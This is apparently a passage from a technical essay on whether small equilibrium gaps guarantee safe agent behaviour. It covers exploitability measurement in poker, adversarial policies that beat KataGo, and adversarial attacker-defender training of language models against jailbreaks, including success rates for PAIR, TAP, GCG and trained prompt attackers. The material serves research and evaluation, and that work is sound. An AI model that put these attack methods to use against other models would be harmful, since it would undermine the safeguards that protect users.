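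Some familiar games meet the definition with a small Δ. In matching pennies, with 1 point for a win and 0 for a loss, an ε of 0.01 keeps each player's probability of showing heads within about 0.0102 of 1/2. In rock-paper-scissors, with half a point for a tie, Δ is 4ε for any ε up to 1/6, so an ε of 0.01 keeps each probability within 0.04 of 1/3.

If an equilibrium leaves any action unused, Δ can't be smaller than ε. A player can play the unused action with probability ε and otherwise play as before. With payoffs between 0 and 1, neither player can then gain more than ε by changing strategy, and the new profile is exactly ε away from the equilibrium.

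*Nash Equilibria in Perturbation-Stable Games* considers a looser definition, which allows many equilibria and requires only that each approximate equilibrium be near one of them. In one of its examples, two players can each stay at home for half a point or go to one of several meeting places, where they get 1 point if the other is there and 0 if not. With ten places, there are 11 pure equilibria and 55 mixed ones. If ε is below 1/6, every well-supported ε-equilibrium is within 2ε of one of these. An ε of 0.01 therefore puts the players' behaviour within 0.02 of one of the 66 equilibria, but doesn't determine which one, and so leaves open where they will meet or whether they will go out at all.

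*Nash Equilibria in Perturbation-Stable Games* also shows that a game meets this definition for well-supported 2ε-equilibria exactly when it is (ε, Δ) perturbation stable. This is because the well-supported 2ε-equilibria are the profiles that can become equilibria when payoffs change by up to ε.

These definitions assume the second premise of the safety argument instead of proving it. That is reasonable for their main purpose, finding equilibria faster. Awasthi and colleagues prove that a stable game has an ε-equilibrium in which each player uses few actions, so a program can search small sets of actions first. The program doesn't need Δ as an input, because it can check any candidate's incentive gap directly and keep searching if the game is less stable than expected. A developer who wants to infer behaviour from a small gap can't correct a wrong assumption about stability by searching further,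 and so has to know Δ for the game in question. There is probably no fast way to test stability in general, but for zero-sum games *Nash Equilibria in Perturbation-Stable Games* provides an algorithm that calculates the stability parameters from the payoff table.

### Near-potential games

In near-potential games, how the players learn can also limit where they end up. Candogan and colleagues prove bounds that depend on δ, the distance from the game to the nearest potential game. Unlike most of the other constants, δ is straightforward to calculate once the payoffs are written out, because finding that nearest game is a convex optimisation problem, which computers can solve efficiently.

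Their Nδ bound for profitable switches limits the players' incentives more than their behaviour. Candogan and colleagues obtain a more specific prediction for logit response, in which one player reconsiders each round and chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(payoff/τ). A smaller τ means fewer mistakes. In an exact potential game, the long-run frequency of each profile is proportional to e^(potential/τ), so when τ is small, the players spend most of their time at the profiles with the highest potential.

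When the town is known to be weak, the generals' game is a potential game, with potential 0 if both wait, −1 if both attack and −2 otherwise. With τ = 0.2, both generals wait about 99.3% of the time in the long run, even though attacking together would give each of them a higher payoff.

If the game isn't exactly a potential game, each frequency can differ from the formula by at most tanh((N − 1)δ/τ), where N is the number of pure strategy profiles. tanh(x) is close to x when x is small and approaches 1 when x is large. For the generals, N is 4, so a δ of 0.001 changes the frequency by at most 0.015, and both still wait at least 97.8% of the time. For two players with ten actions each, N is 100, and the same δ can change a frequency by up to 0.46.

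Candogan and colleagues also analyse fictitious play, in which each player best-responds to the frequencies of the other's past actions. They prove that if a game has finitely many equilibria and is close enough to a potential game, these frequencies end up in a small region around the equilibria. They show that a suitable threshold for "close enough" exists but give no general number for it. The result covers only these frequencies, so the players' current actions may keep changing.

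Without a nearby potential game, even the averages may keep changing. In one of their examples, with three actions per player, fictitious play settles on a pure equilibrium. If the payoff for choosing the same action falls from 1 to slightly less than 1, the only equilibrium is for each player to choose each action a third of the time, but the averages cycle forever without approaching it.

### Which constants a developer can know

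Developers can't, in practice, calculate most of these constants for the games on which they train large agents. Calculating κ, Δ or δ from its definition requires a payoff table, and the table for Go or for a conversation with a language model is far too large to write down. The general upper bounds don't help much either, because they grow quickly with the number of actions or profiles.

A developer can choose only two of the numbers. One is the payoff margin, if a reliable check can attach a large penalty to the unwanted action. The other is the weight w. Training on human feedback often includes a KL penalty with an earlier version of the model as the reference. Leal observes that this penalty is normally seen as a way to keep training stable. In a zero-sum game with a fixed reference, it also limits how far the model can be from a single equilibrium. But the ε in that bound is the gap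 in the regularised game, which developers would have to measure separately from ordinary exploitability.

Recent experiments suggest that developers shouldn't assume convergence, even in tiny games. Leal tested six games with known equilibria, starting with the settings from earlier work on regularised self-play. Only Kuhn poker passed the initial checks. In one of the other games, the low-exploitability runs scattered along the family of equilibria, and two more games had an exploitability of 0.18 to 0.33. Smaller training steps fixed the problems in these checks.

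Leal found these failures by training agents on each game with 20 random seeds and comparing the results with the exact solution. A developer who can afford it could also compare seeds in larger games, where widely scattered results would show that the gap had not fixed the agents' behaviour. Agreement between seeds would be weaker evidence that it had, because all the runs may share a reference that leads them to the same equilibrium. Leal tested neural networks only on Kuhn poker, and only networks with fewer than 800 parameters. One simple network stayed within 0.03 of the results from a lookup table, while an attention network, the design behind language models, varied more between seeds.

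## How exploitability is measured in trained agents

The first premise of the safety argument is that training produced a small incentive gap. To check this, a developer needs to know how much the best possible opponent could win from the agent. A program can calculate this exactly in small games, but in large games researchers have to search for a strong opponent, and a poor search can make an exploitable agent look safe.

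### Exact calculation

Once we fix the agent's strategy, its opponent faces a problem with only one decision maker. A program can solve it by working backwards from the end of the game and choosing the opponent's best action at each decision. If the agent has private information, the program uses the agent's strategy to work out how likely each possible version of that information is.

Suppose the first player in Kuhn poker always bets with a king and always checks with a queen or jack. If she checks and the second player bets, she calls with a queen a third of the time and always folds a jack. If he knows her strategy, he can infer from a bet that she has the king and from a check that she doesn't.

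1. If she bets, she must have the king. Calling loses two chips and folding loses one, so he folds.
2. If she checks and he has the king, betting wins 7/6 of a chip on average and checking wins one, so he bets.
3. If she checks and he has the queen, she must have the jack. He wins one chip whether he bets or checks.
4. If she checks and he has the jack, she must have the queen. Checking loses one chip. A bluff loses two chips a third of the time and wins one otherwise, which averages zero, so he bluffs.

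Over the six possible deals, these replies win him 2/9 of a chip on average. The value of the game to him is 1/18, so her exploitability is 2/9 − 1/18 = 1/6 of a chip.

The time this takes grows with the number of decision points. Kuhn poker has 12 and Leduc poker has 288. Heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player game with fixed bet sizes and a limited number of raises, is the smallest form of poker that people play competitively, and it has about 3 × 10^14. At a billion decision points a second, a program could visit them all in under four days. No-limit hold'em, where players can bet any number of chips, has about 10^160 in the version used for computer competitions, which would take more than 10^143 years at the same speed.

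### Solving limit hold'em

Researchers long thought it infeasible to calculate exploitability exactly, even for limit hold'em, until a faster method in 2011 used regularities in the game. In 2015, Bowling, Burch and colleagues used that method in *Heads-up Limit Hold’em Poker is Solved* to check a strategy they had computed with a variant of counterfactual regret minimisation. After 68.5 days of computation on 200 machines with 24 processor cores each, the strategy's exploitability was 0.986 milliblinds per game.

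This figure is an average over the two seats. The dealer's strategy guarantees an average win of at least 87.7 milliblinds, and the other player's strategy limits the dealer to 89.7. The value of the game to the dealer therefore lies between these numbers. The difference between them is the sum of the two exploitabilities, and half of it equals 0.986, up to rounding.

Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially solved" because a human lifetime isn't long enough to distinguish their strategy from an exact equilibrium. They imagine someone who always makes the best reply and plays 200 games an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, or about 61 million games. A single game's result has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so the lifetime average has a standard deviation of 5/√61,000,000 big blinds, or about 0.64 milliblinds. A strategy with an exploitability 1.64 times that, about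 1.05 milliblinds per game, would still have a 1-in-20 chance of finishing ahead of this opponent. They therefore set the threshold for "essentially solved" at 1 milliblind per game.

The threshold depends on how much luck there is in the game, not on how much the loss matters. The perfect opponent would win about 60,000 big blinds on average over a lifetime of play, but luck could easily hide this in the results. If the game were ten times as noisy, a strategy could lose ten times as much and still pass. A human lifetime is also a short test for deployed software, since a language model with a million conversations a day would have more conversations in about two months than the 61 million games in that lifetime.

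### Finer models can be worse

When a poker game was too large to solve, researchers usually solved a smaller version, called an abstraction. It might treat similar hands as identical or allow only a few bet sizes. The program then used the abstraction's solution to play the full game. As computers improved, researchers solved larger and more detailed abstractions, expecting the results to be closer to an equilibrium of the full game.

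*Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games* (Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues, 2009) tested this assumption in Leduc poker, where exploitability can be calculated exactly. The results are for the first player, in thousandths of a bet per hand.

| Abstraction used for both players | Exploitability |
|---|---|
| Private queens and jacks look the same | 272.2 |
| All private cards are distinct | 359.9 |
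| The only bet is all-in (no-limit version) | 238.0 |
| Players can bet all-in or the size of the pot (no-limit version) | 373.3 |

In both comparisons, the more detailed model produced the more exploitable strategy. The following zero-sum game, also from Waugh and colleagues, shows how this can happen. The numbers are the row player's payoffs.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
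| **B** | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

Suppose an abstraction includes only row B and column c. The row player has to choose B, which guarantees at least 5 in the real game. If we add row A to the abstraction, the row player switches to it because A yields 8 against c and B yields only 5. But a real opponent can choose d, which reduces the payoff from A to 0. Adding A let the row player exploit an opponent who couldn't choose d in the abstraction.

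Waugh and colleagues prove that this can't happen if the abstraction gives the opponent every option and all the information of the real game. The player then gets the best worst-case payoff their own abstraction allows, and adding options to that abstraction can't lower it. But including all of the opponent's options is usually impractical in large games because even one player's full set is too large.

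A developer could therefore solve the training game exactly, report an incentive gap of zero, and still have a very exploitable agent. Exploitability also depends on which equilibrium the solver finds. In one abstraction of Leduc poker, the solver's equilibrium strategy had an exploitability of 345.7 in the real game, compared with 232.9 for another equilibrium of the same abstraction.

### When a weak exploiter makes an agent look safe

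When exploitability cannot be calculated exactly, researchers can play an approximate best response against the agent and record how much that opponent wins. The best possible opponent would win at least as much, so the result is a lower bound on exploitability, apart from sampling error, and may be far below the true value.

In the Kuhn poker example, suppose the exploiter plays the best reply except that he never bluffs with a jack. His average win falls from 2/9 of a chip to 1/18, which is the value of the game, so the measured exploitability is zero, although the true figure is 1/6. An exploiter who also never bet with a king would win nothing on average and make the agent look better than an equilibrium strategy.

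*Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) presents local best response, a simple exploiter for no-limit hold'em. It has access to the strategy of the program it plays against and keeps a probability for each of the 1,326 hands that program might hold. After each of the program's actions, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. It then chooses the action with the highest expected payoff, assuming nobody will bet afterwards.

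They tested four programs built for the Annual Computer Poker Competition, including those that finished second and third in 2016. The table shows how many milliblinds per hand the exploiter won from them when it could choose from 56 bet sizes.

| Program | Exploiter bets in any round | Exploiter waits until the last two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 619 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 574 | 4,675 |
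| Slumbot 2016 | 763 | 3,763 |
| Act1 2016 | 2,429 | 3,302 |

A player who folds every hand loses an average of 750 milliblinds per hand, one big blind in one seat and half of one in the other. If Lisý and Bowling had tried only the first version of their exploiter, both Hyperborean programs would have seemed less exploitable than a player who always folds. Against the second version, which only checks or calls in the first two rounds, every program lost more than four times as much as that player. The first version won less because it made large bets as soon as they seemed profitable instead of waiting for more cards.

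Match results gave little sign of these losses. In 2016, the winning margin in every match among the top three programs was less than 24 milliblinds per hand. Slumbot beat Act1 in the competition, yet the exploiter won more from Slumbot than from Act1.

A fifth program distinguished every possible hand but considered only four actions: fold, call, bet the size of the pot and go all-in. When the exploiter had to use the same four actions, it lost 536 milliblinds per hand, though an exact best response restricted to those actions would have won 90. When the exploiter could also use other bet sizes in the last two rounds, it won 2,403. The program treated each unfamiliar bet as one of its own bet sizes, and the exploiter profited from the difference. The same program therefore appeared to win comfortably or to lose more than three times as much as a player who always folds, depending on which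 bets the researchers allowed.

### Training an exploiter

Local best response relies on knowledge of poker. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) replaced this knowledge with learning, so the method could work in almost any two-player zero-sum game. The exploiter plays many games against a fixed agent and trains a neural network to predict good moves and the final result. Before each move, it uses the network to guide a search. In games with hidden information, the search samples the agent's possible cards with the probabilities that the agent's strategy implies.

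They first tested it on agents whose exploitability they could calculate. The true figures in this table are sums over both seats.

| Game | Agent | True figure | Share found by the exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's dice | Random | 1.56 | 94% |
| Liar's dice | Trained | 1.58 | 97% |
| Leduc poker | Random | 4.74 | 86% |
| Leduc poker | Trained | 4.78 | 93% |
| Simplified hold'em | Random | 8.80 | 99% |
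| Simplified hold'em | Always calls | 2.33 | 69% |

The exploiter missed almost a third of the available winnings against an opponent that always calls, the simplest kind. Local best response found 99% of the winnings against that opponent but only 65% against random play in the same game. Neither method was consistently better, so trying both would have given a better lower bound on exploitability than relying on one.

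Agents trained with A2C, a standard reinforcement learning method, were slightly more exploitable than random play in Leduc poker and liar's dice. In head-to-head games of Leduc poker, a near-equilibrium strategy won an average of only 0.72 from the trained agent, while an exact best response would have won an average of 2.39. An equilibrium strategy is designed to limit its own losses rather than to exploit an opponent's mistakes, so a modest loss to one doesn't show that an agent is hard to exploit.

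The chess experiments are a clearer warning that an exploiter's complete failure doesn't prove the agent is strong. Timbers and colleagues trained their own version of AlphaZero, a program that learns by self-play, and tested it at several stages. The exploiter learned to beat the agent saved after 50,000 training steps, but not those saved after 100,000 or more. Yet even with search, the final agent could beat the standard chess program Stockfish only up to level 5. Stockfish at a higher level would therefore have been a better exploiter than the one they trained. They think their exploiter failed because it never won a game by chance, and so had no successes to learn from.

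The exploiter also required a lot of computation. In a large game, it needed 68 of Google's specialised AI chips for a day. In Leduc poker, an exact best response took 30 microseconds and the learned one took 150 seconds, about five million times as long. There is no reason to train an exploiter when the exact best response can be calculated.

### Measurements in 2025 and 2026

Exploitability can now be calculated exactly in more of the games researchers use to compare learning methods. In 2025, Max Rudolph and co-authors released exact calculations for five fairly large games, including versions of tic-tac-toe in which players can't see each other's moves. Over thousands of training runs, specialised methods, such as those based on counterfactual regret minimisation, did no better than generic policy-gradient methods, which make successful actions more likely.

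Stratego remains far too large for this. In 2025, Samuel Sokota and co-authors reported a Stratego program that plays far better than the best humans and cost only a few thousand dollars to train. The evidence for its strength in the full game comes mainly from matches, as it does for DeepNash. The poker results show that an agent can do well in matches and still lose heavily to an opponent designed to exploit it.

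*Beyond Reasoning* (Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues, 2025) used both kinds of test on Solly, an agent for Liar's Poker. Each player in this game holds a few private digits and bids on how often some digit occurs across all hands. A successful bidder wins one unit from every other player, and an unsuccessful bidder pays each of them one unit. Solly learned with an adapted version of DeepNash's algorithm.

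In a three-player version with three digits per hand, Solly won an average of 17 units per 100 hands against two elite human players. The standard error was 15, so the result was consistent with no advantage for either side. The researchers then trained a separate exploiter for each seat against two fixed copies of Solly. The exploiters used deep Q-learning, in which a neural network learns to estimate the future payoff of each action. Each exploiter had a small network with three hidden layers of 64 units and trained for a million steps.

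The exploiters won about 1 unit a round against a version of Solly with little training and about 0.25 against the later versions. A player who won every round through a successful bid would get 2 units a round. Winning 0.25 a round amounts to 25 units per 100 hands, so a small network exposed a weakness that 100 hands against experts had not.

Dewey and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound on exploitability. They tried an exploiter with hidden layers four times as large, and it did no better, so network size is less likely to be the limitation. A different learning method might still do better, and two exploiters working together might take more from a single copy of Solly.

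*Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks in Legends of Code and Magic* (Rubin, 2026) reports a large difference between two almost evenly matched agents. Legends of Code and Magic is a collectible card game built for AI competitions. ByteRL, the champion, chooses each move with a neural network and doesn't search. Rubin's agent searches through possible plans for its turn. It samples cards that the opponent might hold and evaluates each plan as if those cards were known. This kind of search isn't guaranteed to approach an equilibrium, so it might be easy to exploit.

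In direct play, one version of the searching agent won 50.5% of games against ByteRL. Rubin then trained exploiters for 250 rounds against fixed versions of each agent, using a pool of 32 decks. By the end of training, the exploiter won 90.1% of games against ByteRL but only 61.9% against a searching agent. The exploiter won 69.3% against a version of that agent that sampled more possible hands.

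The direct games and the exploitability tests used slightly different searching agents. In direct play, the agent sampled 64 possible situations and treated all possible opposing decks as equally likely. The version that held its exploiter to 61.9% sampled only 16 but knew which cards were in the opponent's deck. Under competition conditions, the agent could sample up to 384, but Rubin did not test that version's exploitability.

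The 28-point difference is also a difference between two lower bounds. If an even game gives each side 50%, the best possible opponent would exceed that by at least 40 points against ByteRL and at least 12 against the searching agent. The searching agent resists this attack better, but another attack might beat it as often as this one beats ByteRL, so the bounds don't prove that ByteRL is more exploitable.

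Karthikeyan and Pant (2025) report in *DiffFP* that their agents for racing and other games with continuous actions converge to near-equilibria, "as measured by low exploitability". They define exploitability by comparison with an exact best response, but note that finding one is often computationally intractable in such games. A low score against a learned opponent would show only that this opponent had found little to exploit.

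### Upper bounds and certificates

The safety argument's first premise needs an upper bound on what any opponent could gain, including opponents that nobody has tried. An exact best response provides this, but a program can sometimes get a useful bound without searching the whole game by assuming that the opponent receives the highest possible payoff in every part the program hasn't explored. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and the agent's own choices and chance events keep the probability of reaching those parts at or below 0.001, whatever the opponent does. The assumption then raises the bound by at most 0.001. If the opponent can easily steer the game into an unexplored part, the bound is too high to be useful.

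In 2020, Michael Curry and co-authors produced another kind of certificate, for neural networks that run auctions. Such a network takes bids as input and outputs who gets each item and what each bidder pays. Training favors rules under which bidders gain little by misstating what the items are worth to them. Researchers had usually tested this by searching for profitable false bids, which gives only a lower bound on the most a bidder could gain.

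Curry and co-authors changed the network's design so they could write its whole calculation as an integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Roughly, the whole-number variables record which parts of the network are switched on. A solver can then find the most profitable false bid and prove that no other bid is better.

Each certificate covers only one set of valuations. It might prove that a bidder who values two items at 0.6 and 0.3 can gain at most 0.01 by lying, given what the other bidders do, but a bidder with other valuations might gain more. Certifying many randomly chosen cases gives an estimate of the average gain but guarantees nothing about rare cases that the sample misses. The time needed to solve the integer programs can also grow exponentially with the size of the network.

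Mathematical proofs can provide upper bounds on exploitability for whole training methods. In *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation*, Viano, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) study agents that learn by copying experts who play an equilibrium. They stress that these agents can earn the same average payoff as the experts and still be exploitable. The experts' games may never include the strange moves an exploiter would make, leaving the agents with no example of how to reply.

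For simple copying, the larger of the players' incentive gaps is provably at most ε with high probability, given enough recorded games. The number of games required grows with 1/ε², so halving ε takes four times as many. It also grows with the square of a coefficient that compares the situations a best-responding opponent would create with those in the recorded games. This coefficient can be infinite if the agents treat every situation as unrelated to the others, but it can be much smaller if unfamiliar situations share relevant features with familiar ones. A developer who doesn't know the coefficient can't calculate a numerical bound from the theorem.

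*Mean-Field Diffuser* (Li, Wang and Jin, 2026) proves a bound, ε, on how much any one agent could gain by deviating in a large population of similar agents, each affected by the others only through their overall distribution. The bound needs a separate proof because the method trains the agents to maximise their average payoff. ε shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of agents, so it halves when the population quadruples, but this rate alone doesn't give its size for a particular population. The proof also assumes, among other things, that payoffs and the agents' environment change smoothly.

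### A checklist for reading a score

Before relying on a reported exploitability, a reader can check the following.

1. Find the unit and compare the score with that of a trivial strategy. A loss of 750 milliblinds per hand is hard to interpret until one knows that it is what a player loses by always folding.
2. Check whether the score is a sum, an average or a maximum over the players. Timbers and colleagues give always folding a score of 1.5 big blinds, while Lisý and Bowling give it 750 milliblinds. The first figure adds the two seats and the second averages them.
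3. Check which game the score refers to. A strategy that is unexploitable in a simplified game may lose heavily to a bet that the simplification left out.
4. Look at the exploiter's budget, which includes its training time, the actions it could take and what it knew about the agent. It should also have beaten some agents with known weaknesses. Otherwise, its failure against the agent in question may reflect a fault in the exploiter.
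5. Find out how many times the researchers restarted the exploiter. If each training run has a 30% chance of finding a weakness, a single run misses it 70% of the time, but ten independent runs all miss it only about 3% of the time. The most successful exploiter gives the best lower bound, but researchers should test it again on new games, because the highest of several noisy results is partly luck. In Rubin's experiment, the highest win rate against ByteRL was 97.0%, while the last five evaluations averaged 90.1%.
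6. Identify the direction of the bound. If an exploiter wins 0.25 units a round, the true figure is at least about 0.25. Only an exact calculation, a certificate or a proof with known constants can establish that it is at most some amount.

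## Trained agents facing new opponents

An agent can do well against every opponent it met in training and still lose badly to a new one. This has happened to Go programs and to language models, although both had trained against opponents that were trying to beat them.

### A superhuman Go program with a blind spot

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board to surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo, first released in 2019, was the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers attacked it. It learns by self-play and chooses its moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Researchers measure the size of the search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

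Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary program to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position to predict KataGo's replies, but could not read the network's weights. It started from a random network and, as it improved, faced stronger versions of KataGo that used more search.

Wang and colleagues' first adversary won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search, by getting KataGo to end the game too early. Training this adversary took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. A simple rule about when KataGo may end the game stopped the adversary completely. Wang and colleagues then trained a second adversary against KataGo with the rule, using about 14% of KataGo's training computation. The table shows the second adversary's results against KataGo, including games without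 the rule.

| KataGo's search per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo at 4,096 visits is already much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million visits, it takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

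Yet the adversary plays Go poorly and loses to human amateurs. It wins because KataGo misjudges large groups of stones that form a ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the adversary captures the ring.

Other programs have the same weakness. The adversary also beat two other superhuman programs without further training, winning 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the adversary's games and won over 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo for years, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the weakness before.

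If two players alternate colours, an equilibrium strategy wins at least half its games on average. Assuming the adversary played both colours equally often, its 97.3% win rate means KataGo's exploitability at 4,096 visits was at least 47 percentage points, out of a possible 50.

### Defences against known attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developer changed its self-play training so that a small share of games, at first 0.08%, started from positions in which the attack was under way. KataGo soon beat the original adversary almost every time. But after more training against the updated program, the adversary won 47% of its games at 4,096 visits.

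Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first was the developer's own, which by then had been running for much longer. The December 2023 version of KataGo never lost to the original adversary, but further training the adversary brought its win rate back to 92%, with 8% of the computation used for the defence. Another adversary found a different weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit. The developer added positions from the new attacks to KataGo's training, and Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary that beat the updated KataGo.

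The second defence consisted of nine rounds. In each round, the program trained against the latest adversary until its win rate stopped improving, and then the adversary trained against the improved program. With moderate search, the final program lost only a few per cent of its games to the adversaries from earlier rounds. Tseng and colleagues then trained a new adversary, which won 81% of its games against the program at 512 visits, well above the 64 visits at which they consider KataGo superhuman. Training this adversary took less than 5% of the computation used to train the program.

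The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small patches of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The new program reached about the level of top human players but still misjudged rings. Even the original adversary, which had not been trained against it, won 2.5% of their games at 512 visits.

More search made the defended programs harder to beat but did not make them safe. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives one adversary's win rate against the December 2023 version as 65% at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. The table compares this with the other defences.

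| Defended program | Visits per move | Win rate of a newly trained adversary |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds, fresh adversary | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds, final-round adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. The fresh adversary that won 81% of its games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096, and its progress had levelled off. Over the nine rounds, finding new attacks also took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest looking for faster ways to generate varied attacks, as well as training against a population of different opponents or using DeepNash's approach. In the 2025 peer-reviewed version, they again conclude that none of the three defences withstands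 an attacker that adapts to it.

### What KataGo's losses imply about small gaps

Nobody had shown that KataGo's exploitability was low. If it had been one percentage point, no adversary could have won more than 51% of its games against KataGo. KataGo's losses are therefore consistent with the guarantee for two-player zero-sum games, and refute only the assumption that its exploitability was low.

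That assumption had some basis. KataGo was far stronger than any human, and idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium in games like Go. But two copies of a program that alternate colours will each win half their games on average, however exploitable the program is. If both copies misjudge rings in the same way, neither learns to exploit the mistake. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause of the weakness, because the vision transformer had it too.

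The objection is correct, but a developer still needs evidence that the gap is small, and the nine-round experiment shows how misleading that evidence can be. A developer who tested the final program only against the earlier adversaries would have measured almost no exploitability, but the fresh adversary showed that it was at least 31 percentage points at 512 visits.

### The worst-prompt bound for language models

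Developers can also train a language model, the defender, against an automated attacker that writes prompts. A judge, usually a third model, decides whether the defender's answers are safe.

In her talk *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety*, Jaques (2025) argued that this kind of training points towards "a provably safe model". She reasoned that the game is zero-sum and that, at its Nash equilibrium, the defender answers every possible prompt safely. We can derive a similar result for approximate equilibria in the simplest version of the game.

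Suppose the attacker's payoff is the probability that the defender answers unsafely, and the defender can always give a safe answer, such as a refusal. Let q(x) be the probability of an unsafe answer to prompt x.

1. The defender could refuse every prompt, which would hold the attacker to 0. The attacker can't get less than 0, so the value of the game is 0.
2. The attacker's best response is to send the prompt with the highest q(x). The defender's exploitability is therefore exactly that highest probability.
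3. So if the exploitability is ε, then q(x) ≤ ε for every prompt x.

A defender with a true exploitability of 0.001 gives at most one unsafe answer per 1,000 on average, even to the worst prompt anyone could write. If we know only that each player's incentive gap is at most ε, this rate is at most 2ε, as in any two-player zero-sum game.

This guarantee is much stronger than most of those in earlier sections. The payoff is the behaviour that the developer cares about, so a small gap limits that behaviour directly, whichever equilibrium the defender is near. The gap also reflects unsafe behaviour in rare situations, because the attacker can bring about any situation by sending the right prompt.

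Even a small ε can matter if people are persistent. With an exploitability of 0.001, someone who sends the worst prompt 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one unsafe answer. A model that refuses everything has an exploitability of zero, so developers also have to reward helpfulness, which changes the game's payoffs.

### Equilibrium claims for trained models

The theorem behind Jaques's talk appears in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which she co-wrote. The paper introduces Self-RedTeam, a method in which a single model plays both attacker and defender. The theorem assumes that an unsafe answer scores −1, a refusal 0, and other safe answers between 0 and 1. It states that at a Nash equilibrium, the defender's response to any prompt is safe.

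The proof is by contradiction. If the defender answered some prompt unsafely at equilibrium, the attacker could always send that prompt, so the defender's score would be −1. But the defender could get at least 0 by refusing every prompt, so this can't be an equilibrium.

The proof assumes the defender gives one fixed answer to each prompt, but language models usually choose their answers partly at random. Suppose the attacker always sends a request that has no helpful safe answer, and the defender refuses it, scoring 0. The defender would answer some other prompt helpfully and safely half the time, scoring 1, and unsafely the other half, scoring −1. The average score on that prompt is also 0, so the attacker gains nothing by switching to it. The defender gains nothing by improving its answer to a prompt it never receives. These strategies are therefore an exact Nash equilibrium, even though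 the defender would answer the second prompt unsafely half the time.

*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction, noting that the theorem guarantees safety only in expectation. It uses subgame perfection instead, so the defender's answer must be optimal even for prompts the attacker never sends. Any chance of an unsafe answer then lowers the defender's score compared with refusing, so the defender never gives one. The paper acknowledges that computing such an equilibrium exactly is generally intractable for language models, so its training method approximates one by alternately improving the attacker and the defender.

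The rewards that Liu and colleagues actually use avoid the problem in another way. The defender earns as much for refusing a harmful request as for helping with a harmless one, so every prompt has an answer with the highest possible score. If a harmless answer earns r and a harmful one loses r, a harmful answer scores at least 2r below the best one. If the judge is always right, an exploitability of ε therefore limits harmful answers to at most a fraction ε/(2r) of the answers to any prompt.

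Liu and colleagues state that their theorem describes an equilibrium and doesn't guarantee that training will reach one. They also reward the attacker for preserving the intent of the request it rewrites. In their interpretation, this reward restricts the attacker's strategies, so the guarantee covers only attackers that preserve that intent.

If the attacker can only rewrite a randomly chosen request, an agent can again have low exploitability and still behave unsafely in rare situations. Liu and colleagues draw requests from a set of 26,000. If all were equally likely and the attacker rewrote each one drawn, exploitability, measured as the probability of an unsafe answer, could be as low as 0.001 even if the attacker could always get an unsafe answer by rewording any of 26 particular requests.

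Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* that the game should not be zero-sum. An attacker that gains whenever the defender loses can succeed by making the defender write gibberish, which teaches the defender little about safety. In their method, AdvGame, the attacker and defender are separate models, and the attacker is instead rewarded for getting help with harmful requests and for making the defender deflect harmless ones. However, as in other games that aren't zero-sum, a small gap doesn't protect the defender against people with other aims, such as someone who wants gibberish.

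The AdvGame paper claims that its game has a unique Nash equilibrium, but not that the defender is always safe there. The argument is that a KL penalty, which discourages each model from moving away from a reference model, gives the defender a single best way to answer each prompt whatever the attacker does. This is true only if the prompt reveals whether the original request was harmful. If harmful and harmless requests can lead to the same prompt, the best answer depends on how often the attacker produces it from each kind of request.

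### Results against new attacks

Both methods made models considerably safer in tests. Self-RedTeam improved the safety measures by an average of 33% to 45% across four models that had already had ordinary safety training. The 95% reduction in harmful outputs that Jaques mentions is a maximum. It matches one model's result on one set of plain harmful requests, where unsafe answers fell from 6.3% to 0.3%.

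Paulus and colleagues compared the two methods on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded. The first two rows use fixed collections of prompts, and the next three use attack programs that adapt to the model. The last row uses AdvGame's trained attacker, which writes ten prompts for each request and succeeds if any of them works.

| Test | Original model | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
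|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench (fixed prompts) | 31.6 | 16.8 | 4.7 |
| WildJailbreak (fixed prompts) | 69.6 | 41.1 | 8.5 |
| PAIR | 45.0 | 37.2 | 7.2 |
| TAP | 48.8 | 40.3 | 10.0 |
| GCG | 61.6 | 23.4 | 25.3 |
| AdvGame's own attacker, ten tries | 55.6 | 40.9 | 11.3 |

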